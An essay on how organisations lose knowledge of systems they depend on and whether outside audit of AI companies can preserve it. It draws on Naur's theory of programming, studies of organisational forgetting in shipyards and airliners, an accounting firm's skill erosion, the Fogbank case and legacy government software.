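# Institutional memory and independent audit as safeguards against losing knowledge of AI systems

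## Institutional memory, independent audit and the argument that links them

Institutional memory is what an organisation has learned and can still use, whether that knowledge is in people's heads or in records, routines and tools. In an independent audit, a body outside an organisation's control checks that organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria. The two are connected when an organisation depends on a system that its own staff no longer understand, because an outsider may then be better placed to judge the system than they are.

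*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives a small example in its history of a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. One group built the compiler, and it worked very well. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and contracted with the builders for full documentation, annotated code, written discussion of the design and personal advice. The second group still proposed extensions that ignored facilities already in the design, although the documentation discussed them at length. The builders saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Later, other programmers in the second organisation took over the compiler without the builders' guidance. About ten years later, a member of the original group found that the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.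 The people who knew why the compiler had that structure were elsewhere, and those who remained evidently could not tell a change that fitted the design from one that damaged it.

### Where an organisation keeps its memory

The usual account of organisational memory comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 other articles had cited it by the time of Anderson and Sun's (2010) study, *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*. Walsh and Ungson defined organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that people can use in present decisions, and they listed the places that hold it. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, describe five of these: individuals, who recollect what happened; culture, or members' shared ways of perceiving and thinking about problems; "transformations",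 the procedures for turning inputs into outputs; structure, which reflects what the organisation has learned about its environment; and the physical workplace.

Walsh and Ungson also counted archives outside the organisation as part of its memory. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary on a software vendor's site, lists former employees, government bodies and competitors among the holders of these archives. The idea that outsiders keep part of an organisation's memory is therefore 35 years old and did not come from work on AI.

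Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, noted that the 1991 list omits the organisation's own files and databases, which they considered an oversight. Their own study followed a company's personnel helpline over 18 months. At the start of one call, about a missing eye-care benefit, the agent used a call-tracking program, an employee phone list, a benefits database on a separate terminal, the telephone system and a scrap of paper. She did little to the information itself, and her skill was largely in knowing which source to consult. If she had left, the records would have remained, but a newcomer would have had to learn which ones to use.

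In *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2017) draw a related contrast in government between "static" memory, the files and procedures of one department, and "dynamic" memory, which people in many organisations keep alive by retelling it. Drawing on 40 interviews and four policy cases in three countries, they argue that modern policy-making involves so many bodies that no single one can retain the whole. Several scholars reviewed by Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues in *Organizational Memory Studies* go further and reject the picture of memory as a bin from which staff fetch facts. They argue that groups remake the past as they discuss it, and often dispute it. This matters to an auditor because a company's present account of why it made a decision two years ago may be a reconstruction, which can be checked against a dated record from the time.

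### What documents leave out

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *institutional memory* applies the term mainly to unrecorded knowledge, especially the stories that explain why people made a decision or adopted a procedure. Much of this is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have and use but have not written down. An afternoon's interview might recover some of it, but people often cannot fully write down the rest.

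Naur thought that the essential part of programming is the part that is hard to write down. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory when she can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of the code deals with and why each piece is as it is. She can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, so she knows where a change belongs.

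Naur argued that she could not write all this down because of that last ability. People recognise a likeness between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines without criteria they could state, and he held that programmers recognise a likeness between situations in the same way. A set of rules would not solve the problem, because applying a rule well takes intelligence. If that intelligence consisted in following a further rule, applying that rule well would require another, and so on without end.

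Naur therefore described programs as alive or dead. A program is alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers keep a program alive by working closely with the old ones, much as a music student learns under a teacher. Naur called revival from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to throw the old text away and solve the problem afresh.

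That claim is stronger than his evidence supports. He offered two cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and conceded almost immediately that a team might revive a program at high cost and end up with a theory unlike the original. His second case, an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, provides evidence both for and against the claim. The programmers who diagnosed its faults could not think of any further document that would help them, but they relied on the annotated code.

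Survey evidence is more favourable to written records. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 respondents at multi-unit firms, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods, and found that standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory. Codification, the practice of storing knowledge in databases that anyone in the company can use, accounted for the whole association. A survey of this kind cannot easily show which came first, and it does not test whether anyone could do practical work such as repairing a compiler. The safer reading of Naur is that documents help people who already have some of the theory much more than they help strangers.

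### What makes a check an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the companies that build it. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so the paper is partly a proposal by people with a stake in it.

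A company's internal auditors can do some of the same work. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe how internal audits help developers improve a product and check it against regulations before release. Outsiders trust these audits less, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely share the results. Internal audits are also a weaker safeguard for institutional memory, because a reorganisation or wave of departures that scatters the engineers may scatter the internal auditors too.

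Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company. A tester sets the model tasks and measures what it does, and an audit may include such tests. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one component alone. Risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, and a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer. A tester also can't learn from a score why the builders chose a particular safeguard, or who would notice if it stopped working.

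Publishing information leaves the judgement to the reader, but Brundage and colleagues object that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Verma and colleagues argue that an outsider can audit even an opaque system, as long as the developer keeps the documentation, data trails and logs that a systematic examination requires.

An auditor needs independence, access, competence and capacity to do this work. Independence means the audited company cannot use its money, contracts or choice of auditor to influence the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between companies and audit bodies wait out a cooling-off period first.

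Access is what the auditor may see and use: outputs, model internals, training data, logs, documents and staff. Naur's compiler example suggests that access to staff is especially important, since an auditor with only documents is worse off than the second group of programmers, who also had the builders to advise them. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works for a time inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. This arrangement comes closest to the apprenticeship that Naur thought necessary, but it may make the evaluator less independent, because a person who works beside a team for months can come to see its work as the team does.

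Competence is the skill to understand and judge what access reveals. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues ask for deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that bodies without the full range form consortia or subcontract. Capacity is the trained people, access, tools, computing power and money an audit body needs to do its work and keep doing it. A body may be competent because of two gifted employees, but it lacks capacity if their departure would end the work.

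### Four premises and two doubts

The argument for treating auditors as a second store of knowledge about AI rests on four premises. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and a reader could accept some while rejecting others.

Organisations lose knowledge unless they work to keep it. Corbett and colleagues cite the public-administration scholar Christopher Pollitt, who traced the loss in government to rapid rotation of staff, new computer systems that prevent proper archiving, repeated restructuring, a preference for management skills over all others, and management fads. In AI development, knowledge is also lost because, according to Verma and colleagues, developers who work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry tend to regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. Production records are the most direct evidence that organisations forget, because economists can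 use them to estimate rates of forgetting. Case histories show how the loss affected particular organisations.

The next premise is that AI speeds the loss of knowledge when it does the work. Naur gives a reason to expect this: if programmers acquire the theory of a program by building it, people who accept code from an AI system may get the text without the theory. They then have what some call cognitive debt, the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to change or check it. But Naur was writing about human teams, and held that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. A serious objection is that an AI system that answers questions about the code at any hour might do part of what the original builders did before they left, and a team might then understand more than it would have without AI. Controlled experiments can test this for individuals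 by comparing what people understand of software after working with and without AI. For whole companies, the evidence depends largely on what the companies themselves report.

The next step in the argument is that an outside body can hold knowledge that the organisation has lost or never had. The compiler's original builders were such a body. They belonged to a different group, worked under contract, and caught errors that the new team had missed. But they were not auditors, and they knew the design because they had made it. An auditor has to acquire its knowledge from outside, though it can compare companies more easily than any one company can. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several companies can recognise patterns across them and pass on effective safeguards. They also cite pre-release tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and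 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed.

Written findings can last as well. Corbett and colleagues note that in the Australian state of Victoria, the auditor-general's report on the introduction of smart meters is still an integral part of how people remember that policy. A report like this preserves a verdict and some of the grounds for it, but not the ability to run the programme. Confidentiality is another limit, since a company may open its files only on terms that forbid the auditor to use what it learned there at the next company. The most relevant evidence on this premise comes from experiments on what an auditor must be able to see, and from the first outside investigations inside AI companies.

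The last premise is that the outside body can keep up its own knowledge. If it cannot, outside audit only postpones the loss. An audit body is itself an organisation, so Pollitt's list of causes applies to it too, perhaps most of all if it is public. Its knowledge also goes out of date when the systems change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Older audit professions have the longest record of whether auditors keep their skill and independence, and the staffing and budgets of public regulators and AI institutes show whether governments pay for this.

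One doubt about the whole argument is that much forgetting is harmless, and some of it is useful. Foroughi and colleagues describe a long line of research in which outdated ideas hold a firm back until it discards them. *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations* likewise treats forgetting as a way to adapt, in which removing the cues for an old routine helps people take up a new one. It is uncertain how often this happens, because *Recent findings on organizational unlearning and intentional forgetting research (2019–2022)* reports that models of such forgetting multiply much faster than studies that test them. The doubt is stronger where an organisation no longer uses what it has forgotten than where the system still runs, since a program that is dead in Naur's sense may cause no trouble until somebody needs to change it or asks whether it is safe.

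The other doubt is that auditors may fail together with the people they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams suppress their doubts and explain away warnings, and they present independent auditors as a counterweight. That works only to the extent that the auditors think differently. If they trained at the same companies, learned the same test methods and read the logs with the help of the same AI models, they may miss the same things, and their agreement with the company would look like confirmation. Cooling-off periods address loyalty but do little about shared blind spots. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures where feasible, and suggest AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share directly. These measures could save labour or protect secrets, but they would make auditors rely on the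 kind of tools they are meant to examine. Audit bodies could recruit more widely, but they would then be hiring people who have never built a frontier system and have more to learn before they can judge one.

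## What production records show about how fast organisations forget

A manufacturer that makes the same product repeatedly usually records how many hours of labour each unit took. Economists can check whether the hours rise again after a slowdown, a halt or a change of staff, which would suggest that the firm had lost part of what it had learned. They call an organisation's loss of knowledge over time, whatever the cause, organisational forgetting. Their estimates range from a loss of almost all the knowledge within a year to no loss at all.

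### The learning curve and the forgetting term

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft makers needed less labour and material per plane as they built more planes in total. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of airliner production, describes how Wright's estimates led engineers to accept a "20 percent learning curve". On this curve, a unit takes 20 percent less input each time cumulative output doubles, so if the hundredth plane takes 1,000 hours, the two-hundredth takes 800. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. His caution was reasonable, since costs can also fall because a firm buys better machines.

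The classic learning curve gives a plane built twenty years ago the same weight as one built last month. Benkard doubted that Boeing's rapid production of 747s in the early 1970s could matter as much to its present costs as its production in the early 1990s, by which time few of the earlier workers were likely to remain. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, adds that records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay.

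In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple therefore replaced cumulative output with a stock of knowledge that shrinks every month:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here t is the month and K(t) is the firm's stock of usable experience in that month, counted in units of output. The number of units the firm made in the previous month is q(t−1), and λ (lambda) is the share of its experience that the firm keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the firm loses nothing and K is simply everything it has made so far, as on the classic curve. If λ is below 1, each unit counts for less as it recedes into the past. The stock then determines the cost of a unit, c(t):

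c(t) = A × K(t)^(−b)

A is a constant that sets the general level of costs, and b measures how strongly experience lowers them. Wright's 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

An invented example shows how the two equations work together. Suppose a firm makes 10 units a month and λ is 0.95, so it loses 5 percent of its experience each month. Its stock of experience grows towards 200, where the monthly loss equals the 10 units gained. If the firm then halts production for a year, the stock shrinks to 200 × 0.95^12, or about 108. If b is 0.3, the first unit after the halt costs (108/200)^(−0.3) times as much as before, which is about 20 percent more. After another year at the old rate, the stock has recovered only to about 150, and unit cost is still about 9 percent above its old level. Even without a halt, cutting output to 5 units a month would shrink the stock towards 100, and unit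 cost would settle about 23 percent above its old level.

In this example the firm loses nearly half its experience, but its costs rise by only a fifth. Economists calculate K from past output and choose the λ and b that best fit the record of costs, so K does not measure what anyone knows.

### Ships and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the model to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes a summary of their work that gives the estimated loss of experience as about 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3 and 14 percent of its experience after a year. A yard with the same site, drawings and foremen seems unlikely to lose so much so quickly, and later researchers studied the case again.

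Benkard used the same equation for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for each plane, and he had complete figures for 238. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which made forgetting easier to detect than in military aircraft programmes, which usually run at a steady rate. When production is steady, the same figures may fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting.

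For the first 112 planes, the hours fell much as Wright would have expected. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then climbed to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, so the classic curve fits the full run badly. Once Benkard let experience decay, the model tracked both the fall and the rise. He estimated λ at 0.95 to 0.96 a month. At 0.96, Lockheed would keep 61 percent of its experience over a year without production. With his estimate of 0.63 for b, the next plane would then take about 36 percent more labour.

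Benkard also considered other explanations for the rise. Machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but Lockheed was building few planes then, and the second peak came more than two years later. If the rise had come from keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. Another difficulty was that Lockheed chose its own production rate, perhaps partly according to how well the work was going. Benkard therefore used outside influences on demand and cost, such as world GDP and the prices of oil and aluminium, to isolate changes in output that did not depend on Lockheed's productivity.

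His results imply that the pace of practice matters as well as the amount. He calculated that Lockheed would have needed about 13 percent less labour per plane if it had built a single model at a steady 40 planes a year instead of 20, because less of its experience would have faded between planes.

### Estimates of little or no forgetting

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the shipyard data from primary sources in the US National Archives. This let him control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve and examine labour turnover. He concluded that the yards forgot much more slowly than earlier work had suggested, and that the rate "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* summarises his finding as a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year.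 That inference holds only near the top of the range, since at 3 percent a month the yard would still have 69 percent of its knowledge after a year. Thompson's own conclusion is the better guide, and it casts serious doubt on the most famous case of organisational forgetting.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) re-examined the L-1011 in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, comparing it with the MD-80, a smaller airliner from McDonnell Douglas. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the MD-80's costs as company economists in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on the line when production slowed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, described the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Kleiner was a visiting scholar. The three economists first looked at costs in the months around labour strikes. At both companies, costs rose slightly just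 before and after a strike and soon returned to normal. They attributed the rise to individual workers being out of practice and found no sign of organisational forgetting.

This was a fair but mild test, because on Benkard's estimates a three-month stop would raise labour per plane by only about 8 percent. Strikers also usually come back, whereas laid-off workers may never return.

The second part of the study weakens the case for forgetting more than the first. Kleiner and colleagues built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance. Grounded airliners matter because an airline may demand that the manufacturer take replacement parts from unfinished planes. According to Clement, the model closely matched the MD-80's costs without assuming any forgetting, even when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. The model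 also reduced the role of forgetting in the L-1011 figures, though the economists had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and had to use a substitute. They concluded that forgetting plays a much smaller part than earlier work had claimed.

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) examines an American company's overseas plant that makes high-technology hardware components. Two of its four authors, Argote and Epple, also co-wrote the 1990 shipyard study. The researchers used weekly figures from 2001 to 2011, staff records, surveys of engineers and 19 days of observation at the plant. They estimated λ at 1.001 a week, with a standard error of 0.002, and concluded that the plant did not lose knowledge. Small errors in a weekly estimate compound over a year, however, and the usual margin of error would allow an annual loss of roughly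 14 percent. That is still well below the 39 percent Benkard estimated for Lockheed. Because the plant's output was growing, the result applies to knowledge in constant use, not to knowledge after production stops.

The case nearest to office work supports the same conclusion. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no knowledge depreciation. The firm also learned faster as it gained experience. Data from one firm cannot establish how quickly consultants or software developers forget, but the result is evidence against applying the shipyard rates to them.

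### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from changes in what a factory makes. A new model takes more hours at first, and an economist who overlooks the change will mistake the extra hours for forgetting. In 1978 Lockheed began to build a shorter version of the L-1011 with fewer doors and a different cargo layout. Benkard estimated that experience with one version was worth about 70 percent as much for the other. Accounting for this raised his estimate of λ from 0.952 to 0.960, and the implied share of experience that survives a year from 55 to 61 percent. Egelman and colleagues describe a related problem, in which workers wrongly apply what they learned on one product to another. The resulting errors can look like lost knowledge, although the workers still remember the old product.

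Labour turnover explains more of the forgetting. Benkard observed that "forgetting" may be a poor word, since an organisation can lose experience without any individual forgetting anything, when experienced people leave and their replacements have to start again. Lockheed's agreement with the machinists' union made this worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up, and in a layoff they could displace junior colleagues, who displaced others in turn. One vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs, each of whom might need retraining. A company can therefore lose experience in particular jobs even when most of its workforce stays.

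Whether managers stay also matters. During the strikes that Kleiner and colleagues studied, supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the production line, so people who knew how the work fitted together remained and were practising parts of it themselves. The quick recovery after these strikes is therefore no evidence that a firm could recover from a mass layoff that included supervisors.

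*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) uses data on ambulance companies and their workforce to separate forgetting caused by staff turnover from forgetting caused by skill decay, which none of these aircraft or ship studies can do. It found that both contributed, and that the effect of turnover was twice as large. If something similar holds elsewhere, refresher training addresses the smaller part of the problem, and a firm would gain more from persuading experienced people to stay or having them train their successors before they leave. The same would apply to audit bodies, which also lose staff. But ambulance work depends largely on the crew's own manual skill and judgement, and turnover may matter less where an organisation has built more of its knowledge into equipment and procedures.

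The component plant may be an example, because its engineers used what they had learned in production to develop faster testing equipment and new test procedures, which stayed in place whoever was on shift. Benkard noted that the industries in which researchers had documented forgetting by then (aircraft, ships and service franchises) all relied heavily on labour and on learning by individual workers, and had relatively high turnover. He suggested, without testing it, that these features might indicate where forgetting matters most. He also thought that firms could probably slow the loss, for instance by avoiding layoffs or arranging to rehire the same people. On that view, λ depends partly on how a firm is managed, and there is no single natural rate at which organisations forget.

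### What hours per unit leave out

All these estimates depend on how well output stands in for knowledge, and the Liberty ships show one way it can fail. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity gain by letting quality fall, and that estimates of their learning rate changed once he included new data on capital investment. A yard that cuts corners uses fewer hours per ship, and in the equations this looks the same as learning. Conversely, if a yard becomes more careful and its hours rise, an economist may conclude that it has forgotten something.

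*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality-improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car maker and found that forgetting affected the gains in quality, so the loss is not confined to labour hours. This evidence still covers only how well firms perform work they do repeatedly.

Production records do not show whether anyone still understands a system. An economist who tracked only the output of a program that was dead in Naur's sense might find no loss. The testing equipment at the component plant could keep production fast for years after the last engineer who could explain its design had left. A finding that λ equals 1 is good evidence that an organisation can still do its routine work at the old cost, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether anyone there could change the process safely or say why a particular check exists.

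Rare tasks present a similar problem. Benkard thought that forgetting at Lockheed was fast partly because workers repeated some tasks so seldom. Staff may need to repair an unfamiliar fault or shut down a system in an emergency only once in several years, or never. They therefore get little practice, and economists have almost no record from which to estimate a rate of forgetting.

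## Case histories of organisations that lost knowledge of their own systems

Case histories can show whether the people responsible for a system still understand it, which production records leave out. Few exist, and researchers and auditors usually write them after something has gone wrong. A Finnish accounting firm, the US nuclear weapons programme and several US government agencies each lost knowledge of a system they still needed, in different ways.

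### The accounting firm

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described AccComp, a pseudonym for an accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a causal model. The researchers had gone to the firm to ask about automation in general, but in the first round of 13 interviews, three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling to do part of their job without a program that the firm had withdrawn. This is skill erosion, the decline of a person's or team's ability at a task that a machine now does for them.

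The task was fixed-asset accounting for the firm's clients. A company that buys a machine spreads the price over several years as depreciation. In Finland it may record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and claim another on its tax return. For example, if it writes off €20,000 in its accounts but claims only €15,000 for tax, its accountant has to keep track of the €5,000 difference. Untracked differences build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law and the tax office gave little practical guidance, so accountants learned the work by doing it, and before 2008 those at AccComp did much of it by hand.

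In 2008 the firm bought a program made for this task. (The firm used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, and for seven years according to the 2023 paper.) Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated everything else. It also produced tax forms ready to send and answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp's managers knew that their staff still needed to understand the subject, so they appointed one "key user" to attend outside courses and teach the others.

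Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this failure with a pattern from system dynamics, the study of how causes feed back on one another. The management writer Peter Senge calls the pattern "shifting the burden". It begins with a problem that has both a slow remedy and a quick one. A tired person, for example, can sleep more or drink coffee. The coffee works at once, so she puts off sleeping, and in time she needs more coffee.

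The work at AccComp was tedious and difficult. Accountants could make it easier gradually, by working attentively through many cases until they became skilled, or immediately, by relying on the program. Because both approaches reduce the burden, using either one weakens people's reason to use the other.

Reliance also had a side effect. The program hardly ever made a mistake, and the accountants became complacent, assuming that all was well without looking. They then gave up three habits that had kept them skilled:

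- They lost awareness of the steps in the work. The program could display the logic behind its calculations, but they rarely opened that function.
- They stopped keeping up their competence in tax law. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training, because the program would take care of any change in the rules.
- They stopped checking the output. They sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents, and one accountant answered the office's queries by pasting in the program's own text.

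As these habits lapsed, the accountants became less skilled, which would have made manual work harder and made them need the program more. Managers saw no reason to enforce training because the firm was getting more done with the same staff. They encouraged the other accountants to attend courses but did not require it, and they never tested what anyone knew. With so little pressure to learn, the accountants paid even less attention.

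Neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the loss, because the reports were correct and the tax office had fewer questions than before. An accountant could have discovered what she had lost only by trying the work without the program, which she had no reason to do. Managers saw only what the accountants and the program produced together, so they could not tell how much the accountants contributed. The function that explained the calculations may even have done harm, because it reassured people that they could look up the reasoning if they needed it.

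The loss came to light after 2015, when senior managers replaced the program and the main accounting system with a single general one to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked the managers to carry over certain features, but there were others they did not know about. One accountant remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had left out of the package, which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences in depreciation. Nobody knew to make the allocations by hand, and some months later clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. The key user, unhappy with the decision to replace the program, had already left. When the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain figures came from, the accountant said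 that they came from the program's report.

To recover, AccComp hired consultants from the program's vendor, who traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then retaught themselves the work by studying old client files in an offline copy of the program, copying its forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic, reading the regulations and writing manuals. Managers made outside courses compulsory. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no total cost, but one accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them.

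The causal model is more detailed than the evidence behind it. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. They described it from memory, and nobody had measured their skill before or during the years of automation. The researchers showed the model to accountants outside the firm, who found it relevant and easy to follow, but their response shows only that the model is plausible. Part of the trouble may have come from a badly planned change of software, which would have disrupted even experts' work.

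One of the accountants in the 2018 paper had only ever done the work with the program, so she had no skill to lose. Her case may be more worrying for an organisation that plans to automate for decades. Experts who are out of practice can take a refresher course, but once they have all retired, the organisation has nobody who ever learned the work by hand.

The program followed fixed rules, unlike a modern AI system, and it was almost always right. Users of a less reliable system might stay more alert, though they would also need more skill to catch its errors.

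### Fogbank

In the 1980s the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The plant's workers knew how to make it well enough to supply the whole production run. The work then stopped and most of the people left, whereas AccComp's accountants stayed in their jobs while a program did the work.

The most detailed public account of what happened next is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The facilities that made Fogbank closed in the 1990s, and the government dismantled all except a small pilot plant. The makers had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process retired or left. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began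 a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed new Fogbank.

NNSA knew from the start that it lacked the knowledge to make Fogbank, and it listed the material among the highest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material. But the new plant, the first at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules that the programme's manager had no authority to settle. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant in 2003 and restored some of it a year later. It dropped the substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before, even though it had warned against that assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme.

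In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" brought in the weapons laboratories and other plants, but it failed to solve the problems in time for the first refurbished warhead, which was due that September.

The cause was that the new Fogbank contained too little of an impurity found in the original. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, described this in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. As TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can* summarises it, the impurity was essential to how the material worked, but the original makers had not understood this. Engineers later reconstructed the process from historical records, and their version was purer. MSDN Magazine (2016), a journal for programmers, links the difference to modern cleaning processes. Once the engineers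 had found the cause, they changed the new process to make the product as impure as the old one.

Interviewing the retired workers might not have helped, since they could not have described a step they did not know they were taking. The old plant had produced the right material because of how it happened to prepare its ingredients, but nobody there knew that, even tacitly. When NNSA dismantled the plant, it removed the only place where the process reliably worked. Samples of the old material, with a full chemical analysis, might have preserved more than any written recipe.

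NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. In an FAQ reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (*NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009), it said it had faced only the difficulties of any new production line, though it conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. The denial may be narrowly true if NNSA still had a recipe that had always been incomplete. But GAO had found few records and almost no remaining experts, and an agency that needs months to discover why its product does not work has lost the ability to make it, even if it still has the recipe.

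GAO put the overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year. Of that sum, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, on stand-by. The overrun was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. It excludes what the agency had always planned to spend on the new plant. The Navy also had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited for the new ones.

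How much of this was due to lost knowledge is debatable. GAO mainly blamed NNSA for failing to carry out its own precautions, and noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly the length of the programme's delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetent management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained workers or modern facilities. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* took the eventual success as proof that existing maintenance programmes were good enough. Both groups had a reason to play down the loss, because supporters of new warheads were citing Fogbank as evidence that the old ones could not be maintained. Even so, poor management does largely explain the delay. With another year, NNSA would have met the impurity problem earlier and perhaps kept to its schedule, though it would still have had to solve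 the problem.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which designers pass on in person. They drew on the history of the bomb and on designers' recollections. In their view, if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and rebuilding them would be closer to inventing than to copying. They thought a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss without any disarmament.

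Fogbank supports the argument in part. The engineers had records and a pilot plant, yet they had to discover something new before they could copy an old product. But they succeeded about eight years after starting, so the loss was expensive but temporary. Fogbank was also a single material that engineers could check against its requirements, whereas judgements about a whole weapon are harder to check without nuclear tests. According to GAO, the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to the substitute because Fogbank had a record in such tests, and in 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were too crude to show that the substitute would behave in the same way. An organisation that can no longer repeat the experiments that justified a design has a good reason to keep the design unchanged, even if it no longer knows which details matter.

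### Government software that still runs

Old government software poses a different problem because it is still in use. In *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019), GAO listed the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. Several used outdated programming languages, including COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that fewer and fewer programmers know.

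The people who wrote such systems understood both the code and the rules behind it, such as how a change in the law had altered a benefit calculation. Agencies lose that understanding as these people retire. They usually notice the loss because somebody has to make the next change to the system. The Social Security Administration told GAO for an earlier report in 2016 that it had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL programs.

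The same thing had happened on a larger scale before 2000, when organisations around the world had to correct programs that stored years as two digits. MSDN Magazine describes how ageing COBOL and Fortran programmers came out of retirement to work on billions of lines of mostly forgotten code.

Counting COBOL programmers is a poor measure of this loss, because a competent programmer can learn the language from a manual. An agency may hire ten COBOL programmers and still have nobody who knows why the program treats one group of pensioners differently, which is part of what Naur called the theory of the program.

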